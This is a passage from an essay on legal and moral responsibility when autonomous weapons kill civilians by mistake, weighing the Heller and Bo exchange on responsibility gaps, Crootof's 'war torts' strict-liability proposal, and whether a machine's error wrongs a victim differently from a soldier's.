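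Kevin Jon Heller accepts that nobody will be culpable for some deaths, but questions why this should count against the weapon. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does the crew of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller thinks a responsibility gap should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Bo answers that the existing gap is not inevitable. She cites work by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how a strike can kill civilians while the analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone calls it a mistake.

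Heller is right about the commander who could not have known about the model's errors, because her position resembles that of the missile crew. He is less persuasive when a report had documented them. A soldier's honest mistake about a tank is usually over in seconds, whereas officers can keep authorising launches for months after a model's 30% error rate has been recorded.

### Making the state pay without proof of fault

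Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are unpredictable, so some accidents are inevitable, and that no one is criminally liable when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She therefore proposes recognizing "war torts" alongside war crimes. A tort is a wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. The state would be strictly liable for torts involving autonomous weapons, so the farmer's family would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

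She gives two main reasons. First, proving carelessness would be nearly impossible when so many people and components contribute to a strike. Second, strict liability affects both how carefully and how often states use something dangerous. A state liable only for negligence could test its weapon properly, launch it a thousand times and pay nothing for the accidents. If it must pay for every wrongful death, each launch has an expected cost, so officials have a reason to ask whether the launch is worth it.

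The farmer's family would receive compensation in all three versions. This would help them most when the commander could not have known, since they would otherwise have no legal remedy. In the version where she had read the report, money alone would be a poor response, because a rich state could treat the payments as a fee for risking farmers' lives. Crootof would keep criminal law for reckless and intentional use.

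States sometimes pay without accepting blame. The United States offered compensation soon after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault. Between 2001 and early 2007, it also paid about $32 million to civilians injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those killed. Crootof infers that states may object less to paying than to being called criminals. That is plausible, but a government that pays voluntarily can choose the amount and stop when it likes. Its record of voluntary payments therefore doesn't show that it would accept a binding duty to pay.

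Her claim that this would require only a clarification of existing law seems too optimistic. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, responsibility arises from the breach of an international obligation (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Crootof shows convincingly that a weapon's actions belong to the state that fields it, but the state could still argue that it took every feasible precaution and so breached no obligation. For Bo and colleagues, one open question is which unforeseen harms engage a state's responsibility. Liability in the version without any warning would probably need a new rule.

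The family would also need somewhere to bring the claim. Only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction when Crootof wrote, and the United States, Russia and China were not among them. She suggests a special tribunal, with independent lawyers who could sue on behalf of victims. Suing the manufacturer instead would also be difficult. Human Rights Watch lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles.

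If a state owes compensation only when a weapon chose the target, its officials have a reason to say that a person chose it. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against the American department that could not say whether its 2024 strikes in Iraq had used AI. The rule could presume that the weapon chose unless the state produces records showing otherwise, which would also encourage states to keep good records. Alternatively, states could compensate the families of all civilians killed by mistake, whatever the weapon. That would be fairer to the families, whose loss is the same either way, but it would cost more and states would be less likely to agree to it.

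### A soldier's mistake and an error no one made

Even if the state pays and the law is satisfied, one can still ask whether the strike wronged the farmer in a way that a soldier's mistaking his hoe for a rifle would not have. This question is separate from the commander's own fault only if nobody could have known about the wet blade, because in the other two versions she also made a mistake.

Those who see a difference can point out that the soldier looked at this man and considered whether he was a threat. He had reasons for his belief, and might have changed his mind if the man had waved or put the hoe down. Afterwards the family can ask him why he fired, and he can explain, apologise or refuse to. With the drone, nobody judged that this man should die, so nobody can take that judgement back. Sparrow's argument relies on a similar idea, that even an enemy soldier is owed someone who will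 accept responsibility for his death, and a farmer is surely owed at least as much.

Those who see no difference between a soldier and an autonomous weapon killing a farmer by mistake can argue that the farmer wanted to get home, and the soldier's attention didn't help him do that. Many people die in war without anyone having formed a belief about them, for example when a shell drifts off course, and we then ask whether the people who fired it took enough care. The Future of Life Institute compares an autonomous weapon's "decision" to kill civilians with a computer's "decision" to freeze, and on this view the death is a malfunction like any other. If soldiers would kill 20 of 1,000 farmers by mistake and the weapon would kill 10, insisting on soldiers would kill ten more farmers. Few farmers would accept that higher risk to ensure that a person looked at them before killing them.

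A shell hits the farmer because of where he is standing, while the drone selects him because of what he looks like, so the comparison between them isn't quite right. His death by drone resembles the soldier's mistake, except that no one made the mistake. This seems a good reason to demand more than a payment from the people behind the weapon, but too weak a reason to accept twice as many deaths. A named officer could explain what happened and apologise, even though she never believed anything about the farmer.

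But the argument from numbers holds only if the farmer's own risk falls along with the average. In the valley described earlier, the weapon made half as many errors as soldiers, but all of its errors involved people carrying hoes, so the risk for a man with a hoe rose from 2% to certainty. His neighbours with empty hands would be safer, but he could fairly object to being put at greater risk for their sake.
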